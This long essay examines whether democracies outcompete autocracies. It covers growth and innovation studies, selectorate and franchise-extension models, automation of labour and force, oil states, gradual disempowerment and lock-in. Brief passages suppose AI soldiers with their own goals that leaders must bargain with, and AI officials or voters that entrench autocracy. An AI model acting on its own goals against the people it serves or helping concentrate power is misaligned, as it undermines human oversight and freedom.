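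Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, re-ran the main model on the 148 countries with at least 24 years of data and again found a long-run gain of about 21%. They then dropped the assumption that worldwide economic trends affect every country equally. The first-year effect rose to 0.947%, but the carry-over rate fell to 83.6%, so the long-run gain was only 5.8% (0.947/0.164). When they also let economies adjust at different speeds, the gain was between 4 and 6%. Every estimate was positive, but none was clearly different from zero.

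The regional-wave method has problems too. Jiao (2026), in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, checked whether a few unusual observations drove the result. After removing them and correcting the statistical test for their removal, Jiao could no longer rule out that democracy has no effect on growth, but found little evidence that it slows growth.

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, reached a conclusion less favorable to democracy in this century. They used five historical features, such as the death rates of early European settlers and countries' legal traditions, to isolate differences in democracy that recent growth could not have caused. Their median estimate was that one standard deviation more democracy reduced growth by 2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. They found no negative relationship for the 1980s and 1990s.

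Narita and Sudo concede that none of the five features is ideal, and the size of their estimate is another reason for doubt. They put the political gap between China and the United States at three standard deviations, which implies that democracy lowered America's annual growth by about 6 percentage points relative to China's. The actual difference was about 7 points, and China started far poorer, with much more room to catch up. Narita and Sudo say that controlling for initial income hardly changes their results, but it is hard to believe that catching up explains so little.

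Comparisons between two countries are easier to understand but harder to generalise from. The neighbouring countries Benin and Togo had similar levels of democracy until 1990, but then diverged, and Benin's economy pulled well ahead. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) compares the two and allows for the possibility that democracy's effect differs from country to country.

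Democracy is probably good for growth on average, but the gain may well be much smaller than 20%. Even a 20% gain would be a fairly weak force for selection. China's economy grew by about 9% a year between 2001 and 2019, which adds up to 20% in little more than two years. The growth studies also measure elections more than liberal rights. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that civil rights play a smaller part in their measure, and that becoming a democracy by their definition would not turn North Korea into South Korea.

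### Innovation and war

A large advantage in technology could matter more than a small one in output. Non-democracies score considerably lower on innovation, according to an LSE blog post, although China and Vietnam do much better than the general pattern would predict. Such comparisons cannot show whether democracy causes the difference.

Studies disagree about whether democracy causes innovation. Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. Reviewing democracy's advantages in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reports that they found autocracies generally less innovative. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, asked whether countries innovate more after they democratise, and von Knebel lists their work among the studies that found no link.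 Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, found that democracy promotes innovation indirectly, mainly because democracies process information better.

The evidence on open inquiry is more direct. Academe Blog's *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation* (2023) describes a study covering 92% of the world's inventive activity since the start of the twentieth century. The researchers found that academic freedom increased both the number and the quality of patents, and they estimated that its decline over the previous decade had reduced patents worldwide by 4.0 to 6.7%. This supports the claim that free inquiry is useful, but a loss of that size would not stop a large autocracy from competing.

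Democracies also have an impressive record in war. Von Knebel reviews several possible reasons, including better weapons research and more skilled soldiers. But democracies choose their wars more carefully, so their record may not mean that they fight better. Suppose that democracies and autocracies fight equally well, but democratic leaders attack only when they have at least an 80% chance of winning, while autocrats also attack at even odds. Democracies will still win a larger share of the wars they start.

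Caution is still useful to a state. Leaders who fear losing an election have a reason to avoid hopeless wars, and open debate can expose a bad plan before it gets people killed. The selection problem therefore weakens the claim that free people fight better more than it weakens the claim that democracies outlast their rivals.

A few large wars also had far more influence than the rest. The Allied victory in 1945 brought liberal democracy to West Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union did much of the fighting and imposed its own system on eastern Europe. If the spread of liberal rights depended heavily on one war, it was more contingent than steady selection would imply.

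### "Liberalism Forever"

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib extend the case for liberal institutions to the far future. They use "liberalism" to mean a market economy under democratic government. They think writers on the far future have described many possible disasters but neglected the institutions that would respond to them. Their starting point is that today's institutions may already hold most of the answers. The research organisation Forethought calls this a "null hypothesis" in its summary of an interview with them, also titled *Liberalism Forever*.

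Goldstein and Salib identify the conditions that each standard argument for markets and democracy depends on, and ask whether advanced AI, space settlement or extremely fast growth would remove those conditions.

| Standard argument | What it depends on | Goldstein and Salib's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markets gather scattered information | People reveal through their purchases what they cannot easily put into words | Holds, because AI can process data centrally but cannot easily draw out this knowledge |
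| Markets allocate goods efficiently | Monopoly, pollution and similar failures stay manageable | Holds, and may get stronger as AI makes bargaining cheaper |
| Markets reward innovation | Useful ideas remain to be found | Holds unless ideas run out |
| Voting pools people's knowledge | Each voter is right more often than chance | Weaker, because other ways of predicting will improve |
| Democratic leaders provide public goods | Leaders need many supporters | Holds |
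| Democracy lets elites make believable promises to share wealth | Elites have something to fear from revolt | Uncertain, because technology could help either side |
| Elections correct errors | Voters can remove a failing government | Stronger, because the future is less certain and bad rulers could last longer |
| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | Groups disagree but can bargain | Stronger, because there may be more kinds of people and minds |

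The method is useful because it turns a vague question about the future into several smaller ones. But most of the answers concern whether liberal institutions would still serve people well, not whether they would still win. A good public health service may please voters without helping a country defeat a rival. Democracies could therefore lose to autocracies even if Goldstein and Salib are right in every row of the table.

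The method also makes rights secondary. Goldstein and Salib treat property, contract, speech and voting rights as details of how markets and democracy work. Their list omits freedom of religion, which a successful market democracy could deny to an unpopular minority.

### Why leaders provide public goods

The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Under majority rule, the winning coalition is just over half of the voters, while a dictator may need only some generals and officials.

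In a hypothetical country of one million people, the leader has 100 million coins. The leader can spend them all on clean water, worth 300 coins to each person, or divide them among the supporters the leader needs.

| Supporters needed | Coins for each supporter | Value of clean water to each | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300 | Money |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | Money |
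| 500,001 | about 200 | 300 | Clean water |

Even a selfish leader should switch to clean water once the coalition exceeds 100,000,000/300, or about 333,000 people. Adding a few more generals to a junta would not change the leader's choice, because the coalition would still be far below that size.

The size of the selectorate, the group eligible to join the coalition, also affects loyalty. If a million people are eligible for only 1,000 places, a supporter who deserts the leader has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of a place under the next one. Under majority rule the chance is about one in two. Autocrats can therefore spend less on loyalty and keep more of the money for themselves.

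This fits the economist Daron Acemoglu's explanation for the growth he found. He told MIT News that democracies invest more broadly in health and skills, and that many of their reforms abolish favours autocrats had given their cronies.

But under selectorate theory, democratic leaders won't provide every worthwhile public good. If clean water were worth only 150 coins to each person, its total value of 150 million would still exceed its cost, yet a democratic leader would do better to pay 200 coins each to half the population. A leader can also give a right to supporters and withhold it from everyone else, as governments in the American South did under segregation. The theory is therefore a better argument that democracies will provide roads and schools than that they will protect the rights of minorities.

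Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why a democratic leader's incentive would weaken in the far future. This assumes that leaders will still need a large coalition of people. In the interview that Forethought summarises, the two discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could remove that need and make autocracy more competitive.

### Error correction

Voters often know little about policy, which is a serious problem for the claim that voting pools their knowledge. This ignorance matters less if elections are mainly for correcting errors, because voters then need only notice that things are going badly and remove the government. Losing parties accept defeat because they expect another chance, and the same process can change laws, constitutions and the voting system itself.

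The pandemic is mixed evidence for this argument. Narita and Sudo estimated that one standard deviation more democracy led to 350 more Covid-19 deaths per million people in 2020, though they warned that some countries may have misreported their deaths. One year is also too short to show which governments corrected their mistakes. China's strict controls kept deaths low at first, but the government maintained the controls until December 2022, then dropped them abruptly after protests, when many of its oldest citizens had not been fully vaccinated.

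Elections correct errors that voters can see and reverse. They work less well when the damage is permanent or when the victims cannot vote, as with enslaved people in the British colonies.

### Whether the advantage will last

The main objection is that liberal states did well because of conditions that may not last. Von Knebel argues that democracies benefited from educated workers, motivated mass armies and better use of information, and that AI could make each of these less important. If AI systems do most research, he sees no obvious reason why democracies would remain better at research. He thinks the information advantage is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process far more data than Soviet planners could.

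Goldstein and Salib's point about markets is a partial answer. Soviet planners lacked both computing power and the knowledge that people reveal only when they choose between products at different prices. Faster computers solve the first problem but not necessarily the second. But this defends only markets, which China already combines with autocracy.

Goldstein and Salib also give a more general reply, using Karl Marx as an example. Marx identified real trends in early industrial economies, including pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time, and liberal democracies built welfare states. They argue that Marx went wrong because he could not foresee how liberal institutions would adjust. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined that a coal miner's counterpart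 a century later would be an ultrasound technician.

They suspect that current pessimists are making the same mistake. For example, they dispute the comparison between AI-rich and oil-rich states, doubt that one institution could easily become powerful enough to lock in its values, and worry that a long pause for moral reflection would require illiberal limits on growth.

The Marx example is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend a harmful trend and assume nobody will react. It is weaker evidence that the reaction will succeed, and if nobody can predict how institutions will adjust, confidence that they will adjust well is also unjustified. Many European democracies collapsed between the two world wars. Where liberal institutions did adapt, workers had votes, could strike, and were indispensable to factories and armies. Von Knebel objects that AI could weaken the pressures that made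 governments respond.

Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes. Their main example is votes for AI systems. Someone who could cheaply create millions of loyal AI voters could in effect buy an election. They suggest capping the AI share of the vote or limiting how fast AI systems can reproduce, and they think many such rules would need constitutional protection. The example is awkward for their general reply, because trial and error would be dangerous here. If a country gave AI systems the vote without such limits, the new voters might be numerous enough to block any correction.

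## Does freedom depend on rulers needing their people?

Liberal governments adapted to industrial capitalism in response to workers they could not do without. Several writers generalize from this history, arguing that rulers grant freedom to people they need and will have less reason to grant it once machines can do the work and the fighting. If they are right, liberal democracy is less of a historical accident than it looks, because it should tend to appear wherever ordinary people have enough leverage. But it is also fragile, because technology could take that leverage away.

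Being needed has never been enough to make people free, since colonial planters needed enslaved workers and forced them to work. British factory workers could strike or riot, and the government found it hard to stop them. The claim that freedom depends on being needed is therefore about people whom rulers need and cannot easily coerce.

### Why elites gave up power

The best-known version of the claim comes from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000). In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, they asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them, and answered that the elites feared revolution. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that has no vote. The poor are organised enough to overthrow the government only in some years, perhaps during a depression or after a lost war.

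An elite that faces a revolt could tax itself and give the money to the poor. But it has no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed, and the poor know this in advance. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which people reject a promise because they can see that the person making it will later want to break it. Giving the poor the vote avoids this problem because the vote lasts. They can keep taxing the rich in quiet years, when they could not threaten a revolt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on the economics prize that Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson won that year, uses the same problem to explain why harmful institutions often survive.

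Suppose a country's income is 100 a year, of which the poor receive 40 and the elite 60. A revolt would always succeed, but it would permanently destroy half of the economy. The poor would share the remaining 50, so they would gain 10 a year. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures by Acemoglu (2026), gives the general rule: the poor gain from revolt only if the elite's share of income (here 60%) is larger than the share of the economy that revolt destroys (here 50%).

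Now suppose revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, and people value future income as much as present income. In a dangerous year, the elite can hand over at most its whole income of 60. Spread over ten years, that averages 6 a year, which is less than the 10 a year that revolt would bring. Temporary payments therefore cannot prevent the revolt, but giving the poor the vote can. If voters move slightly more than 10 from the elite to the poor every year, the poor do better than they would by revolting, and the elite keeps nearly 50 instead of losing everything.

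If revolt were possible one year in five, the elite could keep its power by handing over 60 in each dangerous year, an average of 12 a year. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore concluded that a well-organised working class may be less likely to win the vote, because an elite that expects frequent trouble can believably promise to keep paying. They thought this might explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state long before it had a powerful parliament, while Britain and France extended the vote. A good test comes from imperial Russia, where Castañeda Dower and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found that peasants received fewer seats in new local assemblies in areas where they had rebelled more often in the years before.

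### Automating work and automating force

The same example can show what automation might do. Suppose first that automated surveillance and weapons greatly increase the damage from a revolt, which would now destroy 70% of the economy. Then suppose that machines also take over most work, and the income of the poor falls from 40 to 5 while total income stays at 100.

| Situation | Income of the poor without revolt | Income of the poor after revolt | Gain from revolt |
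|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Automated force raises the loss to 70% | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Automated work also cuts the poor's income to 5 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| The same, but revolt destroys 95% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Automating force ends the threat of revolt, and with it the elite's reason to share power. Automating work brings the threat back, because people with almost nothing will accept terrible damage to take over what is left. They then gain from revolt unless it would destroy more than 95% of the economy. An elite that replaced its workers while it still depended on human soldiers and police would therefore have more to fear from its people than before.

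But the elite might not respond with concessions. Acemoglu's lectures add the option of repression, which costs the elite part of its income each time. Suppose repression never fails and costs half of the elite's income of 60 in every dangerous year. With one dangerous year in ten, that averages 3 a year, far less than the 10 a year that sharing power would cost, so the elite would choose repression every time. Elites make concessions only where force is unreliable or does lasting damage, so even a modest improvement in the tools of repression could matter a great deal.

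Inequality also makes democracy more expensive for the rich, because poorer voters will want to tax them more. In Acemoglu's version, democracy emerges only in societies with a middling level of inequality. Where people are fairly equal, nobody wants to revolt, and where they are very unequal, the elite would rather pay for repression. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) applies similar reasoning to existing democracies. Heavy redistribution gives the rich a motive for a coup, so highly unequal countries may alternate between democracy and dictatorship. If that is right, automating work could endanger democracies by increasing inequality, even before anyone automates the use of force.

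The model also leaves out strikes. Its poor can put pressure on rulers only by threatening revolt, whereas real workers can also stop production, even when revolt is unlikely. Automation would take that power away, so the example probably understates the political damage from automating work.

Another simplification is the assumption that nobody can take the vote back. French men won universal suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 the legislature disenfranchised 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year. Even a secure vote may give people less power than they expect. Acemoglu describes how elites can spend more on lobbying and intimidation after a country democratises to keep much of their earlier control. In the American South, landowners kept black workers poor and badly educated long after emancipation.

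### How well fear explains the vote

British history fits the model well in places. Riots and unrest preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The Act raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. In the 1850s the House of Commons rejected further reform as unnecessary. By 1867 a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park had changed its mind, and a second Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Germany and Sweden became full parliamentary democracies in 1918–19, when defeat in Germany and severe economic crisis in Sweden made revolution look likely.

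Enlightenment ideas, an alternative explanation that Acemoglu and Robinson considered, do not easily explain the timing of these events. Rousseau and Thomas Paine already had readers across Europe in the early nineteenth century, yet the elites of Germany and Sweden extended the vote much later than those of Britain and France. The British Act of 1867 also fits poorly with the idea that parties extended the vote to win elections. The Conservatives, who passed it, enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where their support lay, and lost the next election.

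"Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" accepts that changing values mostly explain why women got the vote. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never threatened a revolution, and women's votes did not move much money from rich to poor. Since women are half of the population, fear of revolution leaves much of the franchise unexplained and can account, at most, for how poorer men got the vote.

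Statistical studies support the idea that fear of revolution led elites to extend the vote. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each elite felt. They found robust evidence that a greater threat led to a wider franchise. An earlier version of the paper reported little support for the rival theory that economic modernisation was responsible. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar results for Africa and for Britain in 1832 in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But a revolution in a neighbouring country can also spread democratic ideas and give reformers confidence, and this method cannot easily separate those effects from fear.

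The model also predicts that new voters will use their power to redistribute. In Britain, taxes more than doubled as a share of the economy in the thirty years after 1870, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100%. Comparing many countries, however, Acemoglu reports that democracies raise more tax than other states but seem to reduce inequality only slightly, if at all.

Fear of the poor was therefore probably one important reason European countries gave more people the vote. The model has much less bearing on liberal rights. A majority that wins control of taxation has no particular reason to protect an unpopular religion, and an elite may want courts and a free press for its own protection even if nobody is about to revolt.

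### Soldiers and citizens

Military service may have given ordinary people leverage even when they had no plans to revolt. In *The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the former central banker Paul Tucker cites Aristotle's observation that more people came to count politically when Greek cities began to rely on hoplites, infantry with large shields, as well as on cavalry. Athens also depended on poor men to row its warships, and even an anonymous Athenian critic of democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, thought it fair for that reason that the poor had power.

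Tucker gives firearms as a modern example of a technology that made resistance easier. But the evidence that private weapons protect democracy is weak. Von Knebel reports little correlation between armed populations and democratic government. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011. Defenders of the theory reply that armed citizens need only make repression harder, even if they cannot win.

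The evidence for conscription's role is stronger. In the nineteenth century, railways let states move and supply huge armies, and governments had to persuade millions of men to fight. According to the studies that von Knebel reviews, leaders found it easier to raise such armies when they also extended political rights, and most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a vote was a more convincing reward than money because a government could stop paying once the war was over. War was also expensive, and people who paid higher taxes demanded a say.

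Aidt and Jensen found only "some evidence" that war led to suffrage reform. War can also bring democracy by destroying the old government, as it did in Germany, which has little to do with rewarding soldiers. Several cases are hard to reconcile with the theory. The Qin state, which unified China in 221 BC, conscripted vast numbers of peasants as infantry and was one of the harshest autocracies of the ancient world. Prussia made military service universal in 1814, but until 1918 it weighted men's votes by how much tax they paid. More than a million black Americans served in the Second World War, but southern states kept obstructing black voters for another twenty years.

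Mass armies therefore probably helped people who were already demanding the vote, but they didn't produce democracy on their own. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. So rights can last at least half a century after one of the conditions that helped create them has gone, though both countries still needed those men as workers and taxpayers.

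Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy and gives more weight to external wars. But much of his argument against the fear explanation concerns private gun ownership, whereas British elites in 1832 and 1867 feared crowds. He also set aside transitions that were closer to revolutions, where fear of the people should matter most.

### The valley of democracy

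Garfinkel used Acemoglu and Robinson's later work to explain why democracy spread with industry and why it might retreat. In farming societies, elites owned large estates, and commoners could gain a lot by dividing up the land. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also benefit from some things voters want, such as schools. So industrial elites had less to fear from democracy than landowners did.

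After industrialisation, rulers also had more to fear from refusing democracy. Workers lived close together in cities, where they could organise, and a strike in one industry could halt many others. Mass armies gave weapons to commoners. Garfinkel compared the period between industrialisation and widespread automation to a valley with the right conditions for democracy to flourish.

Full automation could reverse both halves of this argument, giving elites more to lose from democracy and less to fear from ending it. Crowds would be less dangerous to rulers if machines could put down protests better than people can, and strikes and refusals to serve would lose their force. Most people would live on welfare payments and a few on investments. Garfinkel expected demands for radical redistribution to grow, because wealth would have no visible connection with merit and taking it would disrupt production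 less. Elites would also gain nothing from educating the population.

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argues that irrelevance is much harder to fight than exploitation, and that people who lose their economic value may also lose their political power. The people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to the economy but had no political power. By contrast, Harari thinks many supporters of Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 could vote but feared that they were losing their economic value.

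But both campaigns he cites won. If their supporters really were losing economic value, the results suggest votes can remain powerful without it. Pensioners are a clearer example. They can't strike or fight, and they rarely riot, but politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. A pessimist could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on their children, who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tried to keep an elected government while needing hardly any of its people, young or old.

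In his review, von Knebel describes two ways democracy could end. In the economic one, the middle class shrinks, redistribution costs the rich more, and they resist it more fiercely, which makes inequality worse. In the military one, governments no longer need mass armies and can stop revolts cheaply before they start. He suggests that rulers might still provide basic services to keep the population content, as Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be unusually stable.

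### What officials and soldiers can refuse

These arguments are mostly about elites and crowds, but governments also depend on the people who work for them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence does more than elections to keep states responsive to human needs. Gradual disempowerment is their term for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. They give three examples of how it could happen to a state:

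- **Tax.** Governments that tax people's work have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. If AI systems produce most of the output, that reason weakens.
- **Security.** Police and soldiers have families among the population and can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that check, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began.
- **Law.** Human judges and officials use their discretion when they apply a rule. AI systems could write and interpret laws too complex for people to understand or challenge.

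The point about security has strong historical support. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But such refusals do not always protect people. In Beijing in 1989, one general refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square, and the government sent in other units.

Kulveit and colleagues think states will automate these jobs even if nobody plans to oppress anyone. A government that relies on slower human officials may fall behind its rivals, and AI administrators don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI advice about which laws to pass and what existing laws meant, until voters had little real influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and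 don't measure how much less responsive any state has become so far.

Tucker cites research on surveillance in China by the economist David Yang and colleagues, who found that more surveillance reduced protest and that more protest led the state to invest more in advanced surveillance technology. If they are right, repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

New weapons could also strengthen a government's opponents. Von Knebel notes predictions that armed groups outside the state will soon obtain fully autonomous weapons. That would give governments a reason to keep people content, but it would also help terrorists. Goldstein and Salib add that AI agents may have goals of their own, so leaders who replaced human soldiers with AI might have to bargain with the AI instead. That might limit the leaders' power, but it's hard to see why such a bargain would protect human freedom.

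### Oil, diamonds and democracy

States funded by oil are the nearest modern equivalent of states that don't need their people's work. In a rentier state, most revenue comes from abroad, the government receives it directly, and only a small part of the population helps to produce it. If rulers grant freedom because they need taxpayers, such states should be less free, as Feinman and colleagues found for ancient states with external revenue.

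Oil revenue can make rulers less dependent on taxing their people, but studies disagree about whether it makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those which relied on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. It found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

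Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harmful effect began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. On this account, the effect depends on who controls the income. Oil probably helps autocrats survive, but not in every case, and the effect is hard to separate from the other ways in which oil states differ from the rest.

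Norway and Botswana are the usual counterexamples. Norway completed universal suffrage in 1913, when women got the vote, and companies found its first major oil field in 1969. Botswana held its first national election in 1965, the year before independence, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit in 1967. Both countries have held competitive elections since those discoveries. Botswana's ruling party accepted defeat in 2024, after 58 years in power.

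These cases suggest that a country that is already democratic can become rich from natural resources and stay democratic. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands also found large deposits without losing their freedoms. Weaker democracies have fared worse. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin in Russia both weakened the limits on their power during the oil boom of the 2000s, when high prices gave them money to reward supporters. Neither country had just discovered oil, and both leaders might have done the same without a boom, but the money made it easier.

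Botswana also shows that elections are an incomplete test of freedom. From 1997 its government moved San people, a small minority, off their ancestral land in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. The High Court ruled in 2006 that the government had acted unlawfully, but the government interpreted the ruling narrowly and kept many San from returning freely. The courts still gave the San some protection, though they were too few and had too little economic importance to protect themselves.

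None of these countries has experienced full automation. Norwegians still do almost all of the country's work, pay high taxes on their wages and serve as conscripts. Oil made the state less dependent on their money, but the state still depends on their labour and loyalty. Norway is therefore good evidence that democracy can survive when people lose one kind of leverage over the state, but weak evidence about what happens when they lose every kind at once.

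Qatar comes closer in one respect, because foreigners make up most of its residents and do nearly all of the private-sector work. Citizens are prosperous and receive generous benefits even though the economy hardly needs their labour, but they cannot vote out their rulers or criticise them freely. The migrants' labour is essential, but they have even fewer rights because the state can deport them and employers can hire others. This is another case in which being needed brings few rights to people who are easy to replace.

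### Taxing privately owned AI

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison between oil states and states that would live on taxes from AI. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of the rentier state and wrote that income produced inside a country, however large, does not create one. A Gulf government owns its oil and sells it to foreigners, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would still need the owners to run their systems and pay. If they refused, it would lose revenue, much as it does when workers strike.

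They add that governments would probably redistribute heavily if AI displaced large numbers of workers, because most voters would demand it. People could use the money to buy shares in AI companies, so ownership would spread and the state would depend on many citizens again. It might not matter if one private company owned all the AI, since a majority of voters could tax it, regulate it or take it over. They cite Norway as a state with enormous oil income that still needs both voters and private companies.

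They are right that who controls revenue matters more than where it comes from, and the history of oil nationalisation supports this. But their argument implies protection for the owners of AI, who may be few. Like the barons who won Magna Carta, these owners would bargain mainly for themselves. If a handful of companies paid most of the tax, a government could grant them favours and neglect everyone else.

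A strike by owners is also weaker than a strike by workers. No government can seize a surgeon's skills, and people forced to work tend to work badly. But a government that seizes a data centre and the AI models in it may be able to keep them running without the owner. AI companies could protect themselves by placing their computers in several countries or by making the models useless to anyone who seizes them. Those defences would give leverage to the companies but not to people who own no AI.

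The argument about redistribution is partly circular. Voters can spread the ownership of AI only while their votes still count, and whether their votes will count is the question at issue. The argument is strongest if redistribution happens before owners become powerful enough to prevent it. Goldstein and Salib say that politics would look very different depending on whether a government owned a single dominant AI, several companies competed, many people owned cheap systems, or AI agents owned themselves. Their strongest criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues say little about ownership. A state-owned AI industry would closely resemble Gulf oil, whereas millions of small owners would resemble today's taxpayers.

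### Automation in late 2026

AI has recently become much better at paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

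The index covers only projects that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, so it leaves out nursing, building and most other physical work. It also measures what AI can do, but companies may take years to reorganise around it. Even so, a rise from one project in forty to two in five within about a year means a large part of office work could soon be automated.

Armed forces are further from being able to do without people. Governments everywhere still need human soldiers and police to hold a city or put down a large revolt. But in December 2026, DefenseScoop reported on an internal Pentagon memo about a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the American military's work on drones and should begin operating by October 2027. Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November to start drawing up international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The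 Science Diplomat, but they haven't decided whether the rules will be binding.

If work continues to be automated faster than the use of force, most people will keep some leverage for a while after their wages begin to fall. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people whose power is temporary do better to demand lasting control than a generous payment, since a government can cancel a payment later. A legal right to a share of AI profits, or a rule that human officers must approve the use of force against citizens, would be worth more than a one-off benefit. But the model assumes that the right to vote lasts. Any such right or rule would still need someone able to enforce it after people had lost their leverage.

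### How to tell who is right

If freedom depends mainly on rulers needing their people, rights should weaken as that need declines, even in countries with strong courts and long democratic traditions. If institutions sustain themselves, established democracies should keep their freedoms and weaker ones should lose them, even when they are equally automated. Evidence on resource wealth gives some support to the second view, but only for countries that still needed their workers.

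Researchers could get better evidence by comparing regions of the same democracy that lose jobs to automation at different rates. They could check whether politicians pay less attention to people who no longer work, even when those people vote as often as before. They could also compare countries where the state owns the main AI systems with countries where ownership is private and widespread. If Goldstein and Salib are right, governments should remain more responsive in the second group.

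For armed force, the most useful measure would be how many people must cooperate for a government to suppress a large peaceful protest. If that number fell sharply in several established democracies and civil liberties stayed intact for decades, the pessimists would be wrong about the most dangerous part of their case. If liberties shrank soon afterwards, but not in similar countries that still relied on human police and soldiers, the pessimists would probably be right. Nobody can make that comparison yet, and by the time someone could, people in the countries that lost their liberties might have little power to act on the result.

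## Could technology make a regime or its values permanent?

Many regimes have ended even though the people they governed had little power over them. The rulers died, foreign armies invaded, or new ideas spread. Some philosophers and AI researchers fear that advanced AI could prevent all of these events and so produce lock-in, in which a regime or set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. A society without liberal rights when this happened might never gain them, even if it otherwise would have.

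### Why past autocracies ended

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses four reasons why governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, social and technical change, and internal revolt.

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years before foreign intervention ended it. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that without that intervention, Hitler would have remained dictator for life. He faced no serious opposition at home, and his own generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy.

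In China, Mao Zedong's death brought an end to his policies. He had stayed in power until he died in 1976, although his Great Leap Forward had starved about 30 million people to death. Deng Xiaoping then returned farming to private hands in practice and made Maoist ideology much less important in daily life, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power.

The printing press made it harder for the Catholic Church to suppress dissent. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the Church destroyed the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 none remained in Europe. The Church could not do the same to Protestantism in the sixteenth century, partly because printers spread Protestant writings so quickly. Protestants also had princes to protect them.

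Strikes and mass protests drove the shah of Iran abroad in January 1979, and his government collapsed on 11 February, when the army declared itself neutral. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish revolts like this one, which succeed because soldiers or police stop defending the regime, from revolts strong enough to defeat a loyal army.

### Caplan on succession

Totalitarian states, as Caplan defines them, try to remake human nature. They have an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy. The main totalitarian states did not last long. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of their fall. Caplan asks whether their short lives were inevitable or a lucky accident, but he has few cases to work with, since the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as little more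 than one case. Less ambitious autocracies have often been durable.

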